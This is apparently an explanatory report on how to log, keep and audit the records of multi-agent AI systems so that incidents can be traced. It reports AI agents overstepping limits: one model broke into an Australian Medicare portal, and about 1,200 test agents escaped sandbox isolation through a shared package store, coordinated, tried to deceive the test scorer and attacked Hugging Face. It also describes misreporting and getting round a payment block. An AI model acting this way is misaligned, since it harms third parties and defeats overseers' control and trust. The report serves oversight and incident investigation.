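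Suppose an operator wants to know how many people's data its agents leaked last month. The true number is 1,200, each person counts at most once, and ε is 0.5. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε = 2. The published figure might then be 1,198 or 1,203, which is accurate enough to show that the operator has a serious problem.

Now an applicant asks whether the agents leaked her data. Her case changes the true count by 1, which the noise easily hides. The definition limits what any other analysis could reveal as well. If an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the log does or doesn't contain a leak of her data, a result with ε = 0.5 can raise that probability to at most

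e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5) = 62%.

With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52%. Asking repeatedly doesn't avoid this limit, because the ε values of successive analyses add up and a careful operator stops answering once they reach a set total. A large ε would allow a firmer conclusion about the applicant but would give up most of the privacy. An operator can therefore use differential privacy to report patterns, but not to establish what happened in a single incident.

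Urania, which Liu and colleagues at Google published in 2025, applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and when it chooses keywords for each group. The model that writes the descriptions receives only those keywords. The team tested how well an attacker could tell whether a given conversation was in the data, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a version without differential privacy. It apparently didn't work very well even without differential privacy, though a better attack might. In one comparison, language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries up to 70% of the time.

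OpenAI's dispute with the publishers shows the limits of summaries. Digital Watch's *New York Times lawsuit prompts OpenAI to strengthen privacy protections* reports that OpenAI says it unsuccessfully offered targeted searches and high-level usage data instead of the conversations. Usage data might show how often people ask ChatGPT about the news, but not whether a particular answer copied a particular article.

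### When several agents hide the same person

Each of these methods becomes harder to use when several agents handle the same person's data, because they may not all hide it in the same way. Suppose the three recruitment agents process a hundred applications in one batch, and their logs contain these entries about the rejected applicant:

| Agent | Entry in its log |
| --- | --- |
| Recruitment agent | Sent the application of [name], [phone number] for checking |
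| Checking agent | Wrote "qualification not confirmed" for applicant 7f3a |
| Ranking agent | Read the notes and ranked Candidate B 41st |

Each log protects the applicant reasonably well. But an investigator can't tell that "7f3a" and "Candidate B" are the same person, or which of the hundred applications the recruitment agent's entry refers to. The redaction has removed the links that would show how a wrong note led to a low ranking.

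The companies could restore the links by using one keyed hash, so that the applicant appears as 7f3a in all three logs. But 7f3a would also appear in every other log that uses the same key. Anyone who can read several of those logs could follow the applicant from one employer to the next and see each rejection without learning the applicant's name.

They might learn the name as well, because a pseudonym doesn't hide what a person writes. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified user 4417749 from her searches. An agent's log usually contains far more about a person than a list of searches does.

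A better arrangement gives each applicant a different pseudonym for each job:

tag = HMAC(K, phone number ‖ job identifier).

The three agents use the same tag while they work on one vacancy, so the investigator can follow the application from start to finish. The tag changes for the next vacancy, and a reader without the key can't link the two tags. Other fields, such as an unusual qualification or the exact time of an application, may still reveal the link. The keyholder can calculate the tags for every job, so an independent party is a better keyholder than either company.

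Changing the tag also hides some problems an auditor would want to find. If the checking agent makes the same mistake about the same person in ten jobs, the logs show ten unrelated applicants. The keyholder can link the records if the applicant complains, but nobody will notice the pattern before then.

Many links between log entries don't need a personal identifier. To establish that the ranking agent read the wrong note, the investigator needs the version number of the shared file and an identifier for the note. The applicant's identity matters mainly at the start, when someone has to match the complaint to a record. A designer can therefore connect the agents' logs through tasks, messages and file versions, and keep the table that links applicants to tasks in a separate store with stricter access.

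Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies link their logs with signed pointers. The checking company would give the employer a signed reference to an entry in its log, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version and a hash of the note. An auditor could confirm that the two records belong together without seeing the checking company's data. To find out why the qualification wasn't confirmed, the auditor would still have to ask that company to open the entry.

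Deleting personal data requires the same links. If the applicant asks the employer to delete her data, the GDPR generally requires the employer to tell the companies it shared the data with. The checking company then has to find her in its own log. If its harness removed her name and kept no tag or task identifier, the company may not be able to find the free-text notes that still describe her.

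## How much to keep, and for how long

An operator can shrink its logs by storing repeated text only once, keeping the records of only some jobs, or deleting old records. Storing repeated text once loses no evidence if the harness does it properly. Keeping the records of only some jobs, or deleting records early, risks losing evidence of an incident that nobody has noticed yet.

### Storing each text once

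Each prompt repeats most of the one before, so the log of a long run gets very large if the harness saves every prompt in full. If an agent runs for 500 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and the harness removes nothing, the prompts total about 250 million tokens, of which only 1 million are new. At roughly four bytes per token for English text, saving every prompt in full would take about 1 gigabyte, and saving only the additions would take about 4 megabytes. With 10,000 such runs a day, the operator would store about 10 terabytes a day if it saved full prompts and 40 gigabytes if it saved only the additions.

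The additions, an ordered list of the pieces in each prompt and a record of every cut are not quite enough to rebuild any of the 500 prompts exactly. The harness also has to save:

- the system prompt and the tool definitions, once for each version;
- the full text of any summary that replaced older material;
- the version of the template that joined the pieces together, since templates add headings and separators of their own;
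- a hash of the finished prompt, which shows an investigator whether the rebuilt prompt matches the original.

Storing each piece only once also makes any single loss more damaging. If the text added at step 10 disappears, nobody can fully rebuild the 491 prompts that contained it. The harness can limit the damage by also saving a whole prompt every 50 steps in a different place. Those ten prompts contain 5.5 million tokens, which brings the total to 6.5 million, still less than 3% of the 250 million.

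Storage is rarely the main expense. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching 50 petabytes of data for unintended activity by its agents. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, storing that much data costs about $1 million a month, roughly the cost of two days of the review. Privacy and security are usually better reasons to delete logs than the storage bill.

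### Keeping a sample of jobs

When an operator keeps only a random sample of jobs, what survives from several agents depends on who makes the random choice.

Suppose five agents work on every job, and each keeps the records of 1% of jobs, choosing independently. The probability that all five keep the same job is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. A company that runs a million jobs a day would get one complete chain about every 27 years. Around 5% of jobs would leave some record, but nearly always from one agent alone.

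If the first agent chooses which jobs to keep and passes that choice along with each job, all five agents keep the same jobs, and the whole chain is kept for one job in a hundred. The flag in the "traceparent" header can carry this choice. The agents can also agree without a flag if each one hashes the job identifier and keeps the job when the result falls in the lowest 1% of possible values. With this method, an agent that keeps 10% of jobs keeps every job that a 1% agent keeps, so whole chains are kept at the lowest rate any agent uses.

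The receiver should be more cautious with a flag from another company. The sender could switch it off to keep its requests out of the receiver's log, or switch it on every time to run up the receiver's costs. The receiver should log any action that changes something, whether the flag is on or off.

A sample gives a good estimate of how often something common happens. A 1% sample of a million jobs contains 10,000 jobs. If a lookup failed in 2% of those, the rate for all the jobs is very probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. But if an agent leaked personal data in ten of the million jobs, the sample has just under a 10% chance of including any of them. When a customer complains about a particular job, there is a 99% chance that the operator has no record of it.

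### Choosing after the outcome is known

Tail sampling improves on a random choice by waiting until a job ends to decide whether to keep its records. Until then, each program holds its records in a temporary store. The operator's software then keeps the records of every job that had an error, a blocked action or an unusual cost, along with those of a small random share of the other jobs.

This works well for problems that show up immediately. In the email case, the blocked first attempt would be enough reason to keep the whole job's records. But every agent has to hold its records until the decision arrives, which may take hours or days for a long job. If one company clears its temporary store sooner, its part of the chain is lost.

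Tail sampling fails when harm comes to light later, because the software chooses which logs to keep using only what the operator knows when the job ends. In the supplier example, Y's payment to the wrong account goes through without an error, and the supplier complains weeks later when no money has arrived. By then the software has probably discarded the job's log as a routine success. Harm that passes through an agent's memory can take even longer to appear.

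### What a model provider keeps

An operator that loses its own record may not be able to get a copy from the company hosting the model. In November 2026, OpenAI by default kept abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It could keep them longer if required by law or if needed to protect its services or someone else from harm. OpenAI holds these logs to enforce its own policies, so a customer shouldn't count on getting them for an audit.

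OpenAI also stores data that particular features need to work, for periods that vary by feature. It keeps saved conversations until the customer deletes them. If an agent runs code in one of OpenAI's containers (temporary computing environments), the files it writes there disappear when the container expires. An investigator might therefore have the conversation in which an agent wrote a harmful script but not the script as it finally ran.

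Zero data retention, which keeps prompts and responses out of OpenAI's storage, requires OpenAI's approval. Some features, including OpenAI's own interface for running agents, don't qualify and may still store data. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for certain models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Anything an agent sends to an outside tool falls under that tool provider's policy, so one job can leave records that expire at different times.

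Zero retention makes some kinds of misuse hard to detect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions, such as when an agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. OpenAI addresses this with a system called Private Safety Processing, which automatically checks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem, and customers investigate it using their own records.

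This protects confidential text, but the only readable copy left for an auditor belongs to the company under audit. A provider could partly make up for this by giving the customer a signed hash of each prompt and response, which an auditor could use to detect changes to the text.

### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how late a breach can be discovered. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time; in US time, the breach took place on 18 June.

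| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

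According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI found the breach because the attack on Hugging Face in July prompted it to review earlier activity, not because of an alarm at the time. The review covered billions of runs and could succeed only because OpenAI still had records from June.

Tail sampling might have kept this run, depending on the operator's rules. Shortly before the breach, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, so a rule to keep every run with a refused request would have kept this one. But agents that search the web have requests refused so often that many operators would find such a rule too broad.

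If OpenAI had deleted these records after 30 days, as it does by default with customers' abuse-monitoring logs, they would have been gone on 19 July, more than three weeks before 12 August. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems didn't apply to this case, but it is a useful comparison. Keeping the records for six months would have preserved them until 19 December, long enough for the discovery, the report to Australia and the release of the documents in November, but not for anyone who reopened the case in January 2027.

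One incident can't establish how long to keep logs, and an operator's own statistics may be misleading. If an operator deletes its logs after 30 days, every incident it finds in them will be less than 30 days old. Its figures will seem to confirm that 30 days is long enough, because they leave out incidents that take longer to discover.

The affected organisation needs old records too. Services Australia first saw the email 84 days after the breach. If its server logs had gone back only 60 days, it would have had to rely on the "supporting evidence" that OpenAI offered. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The answer also depends on what those systems recorded in June. An auditor can compare two parties' records of an event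 only until one of them deletes its own.

OpenAI's account of the breach also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said a review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Later that month, in the statement relayed by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Whatever the reason for the change, a company that deletes the text after sending its first report can't correct this kind of mistake.

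### Full content for months, a skeleton for longer

These cases suggest keeping the log in two tiers. The first holds the full content, including prompts, retrieved text, tool arguments and results, and reasoning, and the operator deletes it fairly soon. The second records actions and the links between them, and the operator keeps it much longer. It contains the times, the agent and job identifiers, the parent of each task, the permissions, approvals and refusals, the destination of each tool call, the versions of shared files, and hashes of the deleted text.

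The skeleton is small. At about 500 bytes per entry, roughly what Shah and Kathrotia and Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their records, a run of 500 steps takes 250 kilobytes, compared with 4 megabytes for the text. It should cover every job, without sampling. In the supplier example, the two tiers could answer these questions:

| Question | With the full content | With the skeleton alone |
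| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gave Y the task, and could Y make this payment? | Yes | Yes, if the operator has kept the policy version |
| Which version of the supplier file did Y read? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the wrong account number in that version? | Yes | Only if someone can produce the file, so that its hash can be compared |
| Did R misread its source, or was the source wrong? | Yes | No |
| Did the same web page mislead other agents? | Yes | Only where the log has the same address or hash |

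The main weakness of a skeleton is that it leaves out the text of requests and responses, which contained the evidence of the Medicare breach. The model had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the portal's public reporting interface. The public uses that interface legitimately, so a list of destinations would have shown only that the agent contacted a statistics service.

The operator can reduce this risk by scanning the full content with its newest detection rules just before deleting it. In the 500-step run, the scan reads 1 million tokens once, far fewer than the 250 million that the agent's model received. The scan still can't catch a type of attack that nobody has learned to recognise.

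For agents that can act on other organisations' systems, keeping full content for 90 days and the skeleton for at least a year would be a reasonable start. In the Medicare case, full content kept for 90 days would have been available until 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email. If prompts are part of the logs that the AI Act requires an operator to keep for six months, the operator can't delete them at 90 days. For an agent that only reformats documents, a week of full content may be plenty.

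### Freezing records after an alarm

Both tiers need an exception that stops deletion as soon as something seems to have gone wrong. A complaint, a policy alarm, a legal claim, a warning from another company or a near miss should each trigger it. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect near misses as well as accidents. A blocked attempt to send out customer data, for example, may be the only warning before a successful one.

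When the harness freezes a job, it should also follow the links backwards to freeze the runs that wrote any file or memory the agent read, and forwards to freeze the runs that used its output. In the supplier example, a complaint about Y's payment should also trigger a freeze of R's run and any other payment from version 7. After a serious incident, the operator may need to freeze every recent run of the same model, because similar breaches may have gone unnoticed. The Medicare run had no link to the attack on Hugging Face, so under a 30-day rule, only a broad freeze before 19 July would have saved it.

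A broad freeze also keeps the data of many people unconnected to the incident, as the order to preserve ChatGPT logs did. It should therefore have a date by which someone outside the team under investigation decides whether to narrow, extend or end it.

If other companies' agents took part, the freeze has to reach those companies before their own deletion dates. The contract with each company can require it to stop deleting records within a day of receiving a notice, and to reply with the number of records it holds for the job and their latest hash, so that any later deletion can be detected.

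## Testing whether faults can be traced from the log

Even a log with carefully chosen fields and linked, protected records may not let an outsider work out what went wrong. Designers can test this with failure attribution, a task in which someone receives the log of a failed multi-agent run and has to name the agent and the step responsible. Researchers mostly use the task to measure how well language models can debug, but a few have also varied what the log contains. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on which fields matter.

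### Which step counts as responsible

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that much later work has adopted. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, let the run continue from there, and call the result τ′. The mistake was decisive if

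Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as responsible.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error but let it through, they hold that agent responsible, because the system could still have recovered until then.

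The two rules can trace the same failure to different agents. In the supplier example, R writes a wrong account number into version 7 of the file, and Y pays from version 7 although P told it to use only version 6. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the fault lies with R, whose mistake came first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it probably lies with Y, since the money would have reached the right account if Y had followed its instruction. An auditor should therefore choose the rule before reading the log.

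Experts also disagree when they apply the same rule. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Before any discussion, agreement between Chen and colleagues' annotators was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Disagreement was greater when annotators could flag as many steps as they liked. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experts did this for 289 failed runs. Of the steps that anyone flagged, only 16.2% were flagged by all three experts, and 56.1% were flagged by just one. Some of the disagreement must come from how strict each expert was, but analysts can also differ about what the agents should have done. In the paper's example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first, and another accepts starting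 with code. More detail about the run wouldn't settle that, but a written instruction would, which is another reason to log the instructions and policies in force.

### From 14% to nearly half

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to label the 184 failed runs in Who&When. A program had assembled the agents for 126 of them, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full text each one received.

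GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent at fault and was correct 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake was best for naming the step, but was correct only 14.2% of the time. Repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake ranked between the other two on both measures. On the short logs from program-assembled teams, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing, which is correct 19% of the time. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

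*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built team's runs but the right step in only 6.9%. Naming the right agent is less useful without the right step, because a company that blames the right agent for the wrong action may repair something that worked.

The 14.2% could reflect a weak reader, a doubtful answer key or a log that lacks the evidence, and later studies suggest that all three contributed.

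Newer models and better methods of reading the log have made a large difference. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods with 2026 models and compared them with their own, *CoLFA*. CoLFA starts from the final result and works backwards, following handovers between agents and any distinctive number or phrase that appears in several steps. It then shows the model those steps in detail and the whole run in outline. In its best test on Who&When, it found the right step in 46.7% of runs. Newer models alone explain only part of the gain, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 28.3% when it read the whole log at once and 46.2% with CoLFA.

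In those tests, the model also had the correct answer to the question the agents had failed to answer, which an investigator may not have. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports about the same accuracy without that answer. Using Claude Opus 5, its method found the right step in 55.2% of runs by the program-assembled teams and 29.3% of runs by the hand-built team, or about 47% overall.

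Faults in longer runs remain hard to trace. On LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step in at most 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. Runs with several agents also seem harder than single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on Who&When Pro, a later collection, because scores on them were already close to the maximum.

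The evidence from two other projects is thinner. According to Shah and Kathrotia, models built to handle long texts did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, a set of human-annotated traces. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that AgenTracer, a specialist model with 8 billion parameters, beat larger models on Who&When. But Chen and colleagues found no runnable code for AgenTracer or three similar methods, and they couldn't match the published results when they tried to rebuild the methods.

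Scores also depend on the answer key, because a model that names a reasonable step gets no credit if the key names another. To allow for this, In and colleagues asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it had flagged them, and compared the ranking with the experts' ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built team's runs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Its ranking is useful as a shortlist, but the match is too weak to support a finding of responsibility.

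### What readers lose when the log omits the inputs

Chen and colleagues tested the contents of the log directly. They placed a program between the agents and the model, which recorded every request and reply, and made 380 runs with three systems. Of these runs, 220 failed, and three annotators labelled the failures from the full traces. GPT-4o then looked for the fault, opening individual steps as it needed them, while the researchers hid parts of the record:

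| What the reader could see | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The inputs are everything an agent received before it acted, including its task, messages from other agents and any context the harness added. The system description covers the overall task, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the design and code. Tool calls and their results count as outputs, so the last row resembles a log of what the agents said and did.

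The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is relative. In absolute terms, the full trace added 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%, which is still a large effect for a change in the log alone.

Hiding the inputs lowered the score by 11 points and hiding the description lowered it by 7, but hiding both lowered it by only 13, less than the sum of 18. The two probably overlap, since an agent's standing instructions can appear in both. A designer who can keep only one should keep the inputs, although they are likely to be larger and more sensitive.

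Logging inputs helps because they show whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs (about 39 of 184), a developer could not reliably identify the fault from the outputs. Some of the low scores on Who&When therefore reflect missing evidence.

The experiment removed all the inputs at once, so it can't show whether the benefit came from the agents' instructions, the messages they sent each other or the documents they retrieved, or whether a smaller record, such as message links and file versions, would do nearly as well. GPT-4o is also an old model. A stronger one might make better use of the inputs, which would widen the gap, or guess more of what is missing, which would narrow it.

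Even with the full trace, the reader failed to identify the faulty step in 70% of runs. Early faults were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% for faults in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third, probably because a bad plan can look reasonable until a later step that relies on it fails.

Rerunning part of a job raised step accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues had the reader propose up to three suspect steps, then restarted the run at each one with a corrected input and watched the next three steps. This method requires a working copy of the system, which an outside auditor will seldom have.

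Even when a log is complete, the reader may trace faults more accurately from a selection of it. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the complete text of every step instead of CoLFA's selection, accuracy on LongRCA fell from 23.6% to 19.3%, and the method processed 2.3 times as much text. CoLFA has to infer the connections between steps from names and repeated numbers. A log that recorded parent tasks and file versions would already contain many of these connections.

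### Testing individual fields

Shah and Kathrotia tested more specific fields, using runs with planted faults. Removing the links between inputs and outputs reduced step accuracy the most, by about half. Without the fields for approvals and cached model state, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.0%, and without the record of what changed when the harness rewrote text, it fell to 83.3%. A trace with OpenTelemetry's usual fields reached only 10.8%. With that trace, the checking program also wrongly flagged 35% of the clean runs because it had no approval records.

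Removing fields reduced the number of faulty runs solved by 60, 40 and 18 out of 120. These drops add up to exactly the 118 that the full record solved, so each fault apparently depended on one group of fields. The size of each drop therefore mostly reflects how many faults of that kind the researchers had planted. The experiment shows that each group of fields can be indispensable, but it doesn't show which group a real investigation would need most often.

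### When there is no log to read

An agent's output can still exist after its log is gone, for example because someone pasted it into a report. Nian and colleagues describe experiments with implicit execution tracing, which works like a watermark. As an agent's model writes, the method uses a secret key to slightly change the model's probability of choosing certain words. An auditor with the keys scores the finished text one sliding window at a time and marks where one agent's writing stops and another's begins.

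The experiments used teams of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, and the passages it recovered overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages well, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity measure. That order doesn't show which agents communicated with each other, and the method can't recover this information.

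The results were much weaker in a test that removed every agent identifier. Agent-level attribution was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Nian and colleagues call this non-trivial, but if the figure is a simple share of correct answers, it is no better than guessing, since a random choice among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time.

The watermark must also be in the text before the incident, so a company that rents its model would need the provider's help. The method also works only where the model has some choice of words. It has none when writing a supplier's account number, so a watermark couldn't show which agent wrote the wrong number. At best, the auditor learns which agent wrote a passage, and still has to find out what that agent had read and what it was allowed to do.

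### An acceptance test for the log

A company can use the same approach to test its own log before relying on it:

1. The test team runs the system on invented data and collects jobs that it reliably completes correctly.
2. In most of these jobs the team plants a fault, and it keeps the runs in which the fault changes the outcome. It leaves the other jobs clean.
3. The team writes down the answers to a fixed list of questions and seals them.
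4. An outsider receives the log and the questions, but no source code, no working copy of the system and no help from the developers. For each question, the outsider gives an answer and cites the entries that support it, or states that the log doesn't settle the matter.
5. The team scores the answers, then repeats the test with selected fields removed.

Step 2 applies Zhang and colleagues' definition, since the team has seen the same job succeed without the fault. Model outputs vary from run to run, so the team should repeat each job several times with the fault and several times without it.

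For the supplier payments, the faults might include these:

| Planted fault | Question for the outsider | Evidence that should settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P's message to Y loses the instruction to use version 6 | Did Y ignore the instruction or never receive it? | Y's assembled prompt |
| R copies a wrong account number from a web page | Where did the number come from? | R's inputs and the file version it wrote |
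| Y splits a payment after a policy check blocks it | Did Y get round the limit? | The refused action and its reason |
| Someone raises the amount after a person has approved it | Did anyone approve this payment? | The approval, with the exact action |
| A checking agent reports success without checking | Did any agent verify the number? | The checking agent's tool calls |
| A note from an earlier job misleads Y | Which run wrote the note? | The source saved with the memory |

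Someone who didn't design the log should choose the faults. Otherwise the test will tend to contain the problems that the log was built to explain, as in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment. MAST, a classification of multi-agent failures, is a useful starting point. *Dittany* (2026) summarises it as covering failures in the specification and design of the system, in how agents work together, and in checking the result and knowing when to stop. MAST's collection of about 1,600 runs can't replace the test, because it labels the type of failure but not the step where it occurred.

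The faults should also occur at different points in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores. If most faults come early, an outsider who always blames the planner will score well without reading much of the log. The team should calculate what such guessing would score and report how far the outsider exceeded it.

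Some runs need more than one planted fault, because real incidents often have several causes. On AEGIS, a collection that includes such runs, *AgentSoV* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's first choice was correct in 67.9% of cases, but that it identified the complete set of faults in 8.3%, compared with 9.0% for random guessing. An investigator who stops at the first plausible fault may therefore miss the rest. A run with a single planted fault can also have several defensible answers, as *DeFA* (2026) notes for some runs in Who&When Pro. The sealed key should list them all.

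### Scoring the log instead of the reader

A wrong answer may mean that the log is inadequate or that the outsider overlooked something. To find out which, a member of the test team who knows the answer tries to prove it from the log alone. If they can, the evidence is there and the company needs better search tools or a more experienced reader. If they can't, a field is missing. The team should also count confident wrong answers separately from "I can't tell from the log", because the confident wrong answers would lead people to blame the wrong agent or company.

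The outsider's citations show which fields they used, and removing a field shows whether other evidence could replace it. People are hard to test this way because they remember runs they have already investigated. A language model starts each test with no memory of earlier ones, so the team can give it the same runs with different fields missing. The team should then confirm the most important results with people who haven't seen those runs.

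The test takes a manageable amount of time. Expert annotators for In and colleagues took about 31 minutes on each of the hand-built team's runs and 14 minutes on each of the shorter ones. At half an hour per run, an outsider could read 60 logs in 30 hours.

The number of faults limits what the company can conclude. If the outsider traces all n faults of a certain kind, the true share that the log can't explain could still be as high as

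1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n,

at 95% confidence. With 30 faults that is about 10%, and with 60 it is about 5%. A perfect score on six faults leaves the possibility that the log fails in nearly 40% of such cases.

The company should also run the test on the log as a real investigator would find it, once after redaction and again after the operator has deleted the full text and kept only the skeleton. If two companies share the job, each should supply only the records it has agreed to provide.

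### Failures that nobody planted

The formula applies only to faults like those in the test, but an investigator depends most on the log when a failure is of a kind the team didn't imagine. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a test team might easily have planted a faulty message between two agents, but it would have been much less likely to plant an unsanctioned message board. If a fault travels through an unrecorded channel, the outsider may find no trace of it, however well the log worked in the test.

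The test also makes the outsider's job easier than it would be in a real investigation. The outsider knows that many of the runs contain a fault and has a list of questions. After a real complaint, the investigator may not know which run to open, or whether anything went wrong. A harness that writes an accurate log during the test may write a false one later, so the company has to test separately whether it can detect altered records.

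For the same reason, a field that no one cited isn't necessarily useless. The test may have contained no fault that required it. The team should hesitate to drop such a field if it is easy to keep and reveals little about anyone.

Some of the planted faults should be ones the team did not think of itself. A second team can choose them without telling the first, and the company can recreate incidents that other operators have published. It should also add its own incidents and near misses to the set as they occur, starting with any it could not explain from its log.

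## Reconstructing an incident with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Afterwards, people who had not been present had to work out what roughly 1,200 agents had done, using records that nobody had designed for that purpose.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and meant to keep the agents apart from each other and the internet. But they could all install software from a shared store, run on Artifactory software, and some found they could leave messages there.

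Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on this improvised message board were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board from 8 to 13 July. The agents spent much of that time looking for a way to deceive the program that scored the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

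### The transcripts the investigators received

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report.

They had two kinds of record. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, nearly 90% of which were fragments of some 6,000 files. The other was a set of transcripts with the raw chain of thought, which grew as the investigation went on:

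| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Nothing they were confident of |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about the rules, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 from a new search, some of which they already had, making about 1,300 in all | Who wrote and read which messages, and how the agents' joint projects developed |

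OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. To see how much this search had missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, but the investigators could find who had written only three in the transcripts they had. OpenAI later found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

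For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the message board. This search was simpler and didn't require knowing what an attack would look like. It also found agents that had done preparatory work without interacting with Hugging Face.

The larger set of transcripts changed the findings considerably. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. They also found false entries in some transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had stopped at 285 transcripts, they would have had plenty of evidence about the break-in but a poor idea of how it came about.

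### Tracing 100 messages to the actions that wrote them

On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues repeated their test on the full set of transcripts:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
2. For each message, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that had written it.
3. If the search failed, the AI agent tried again by other routes, for example by looking for a script that could have posted the message.

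The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only an agent in the set that had written the message or started a script that did. (The report's breakdown of the seven messages without an exact action adds up to eight, so it probably counts one twice.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The figures differ because some of those agents' transcripts were incomplete.

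If 93 of the 100 sampled messages are traceable to an action, the true share could be from about 86% to 97%. If 99 are traceable to an agent, the true share could be as low as about 95%, so "well over 95%" is slightly too strong.

The check was possible because the board, though not intended as a log, recorded the same events separately from the transcripts. When a transcript lost part of a run, the board still had the messages from that part. Any operator whose agents write to a shared store could run this check routinely, not just after an incident.

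The sample came from the board and the search for transcripts used the board's address, so both would miss any agent that communicated only by some other route.

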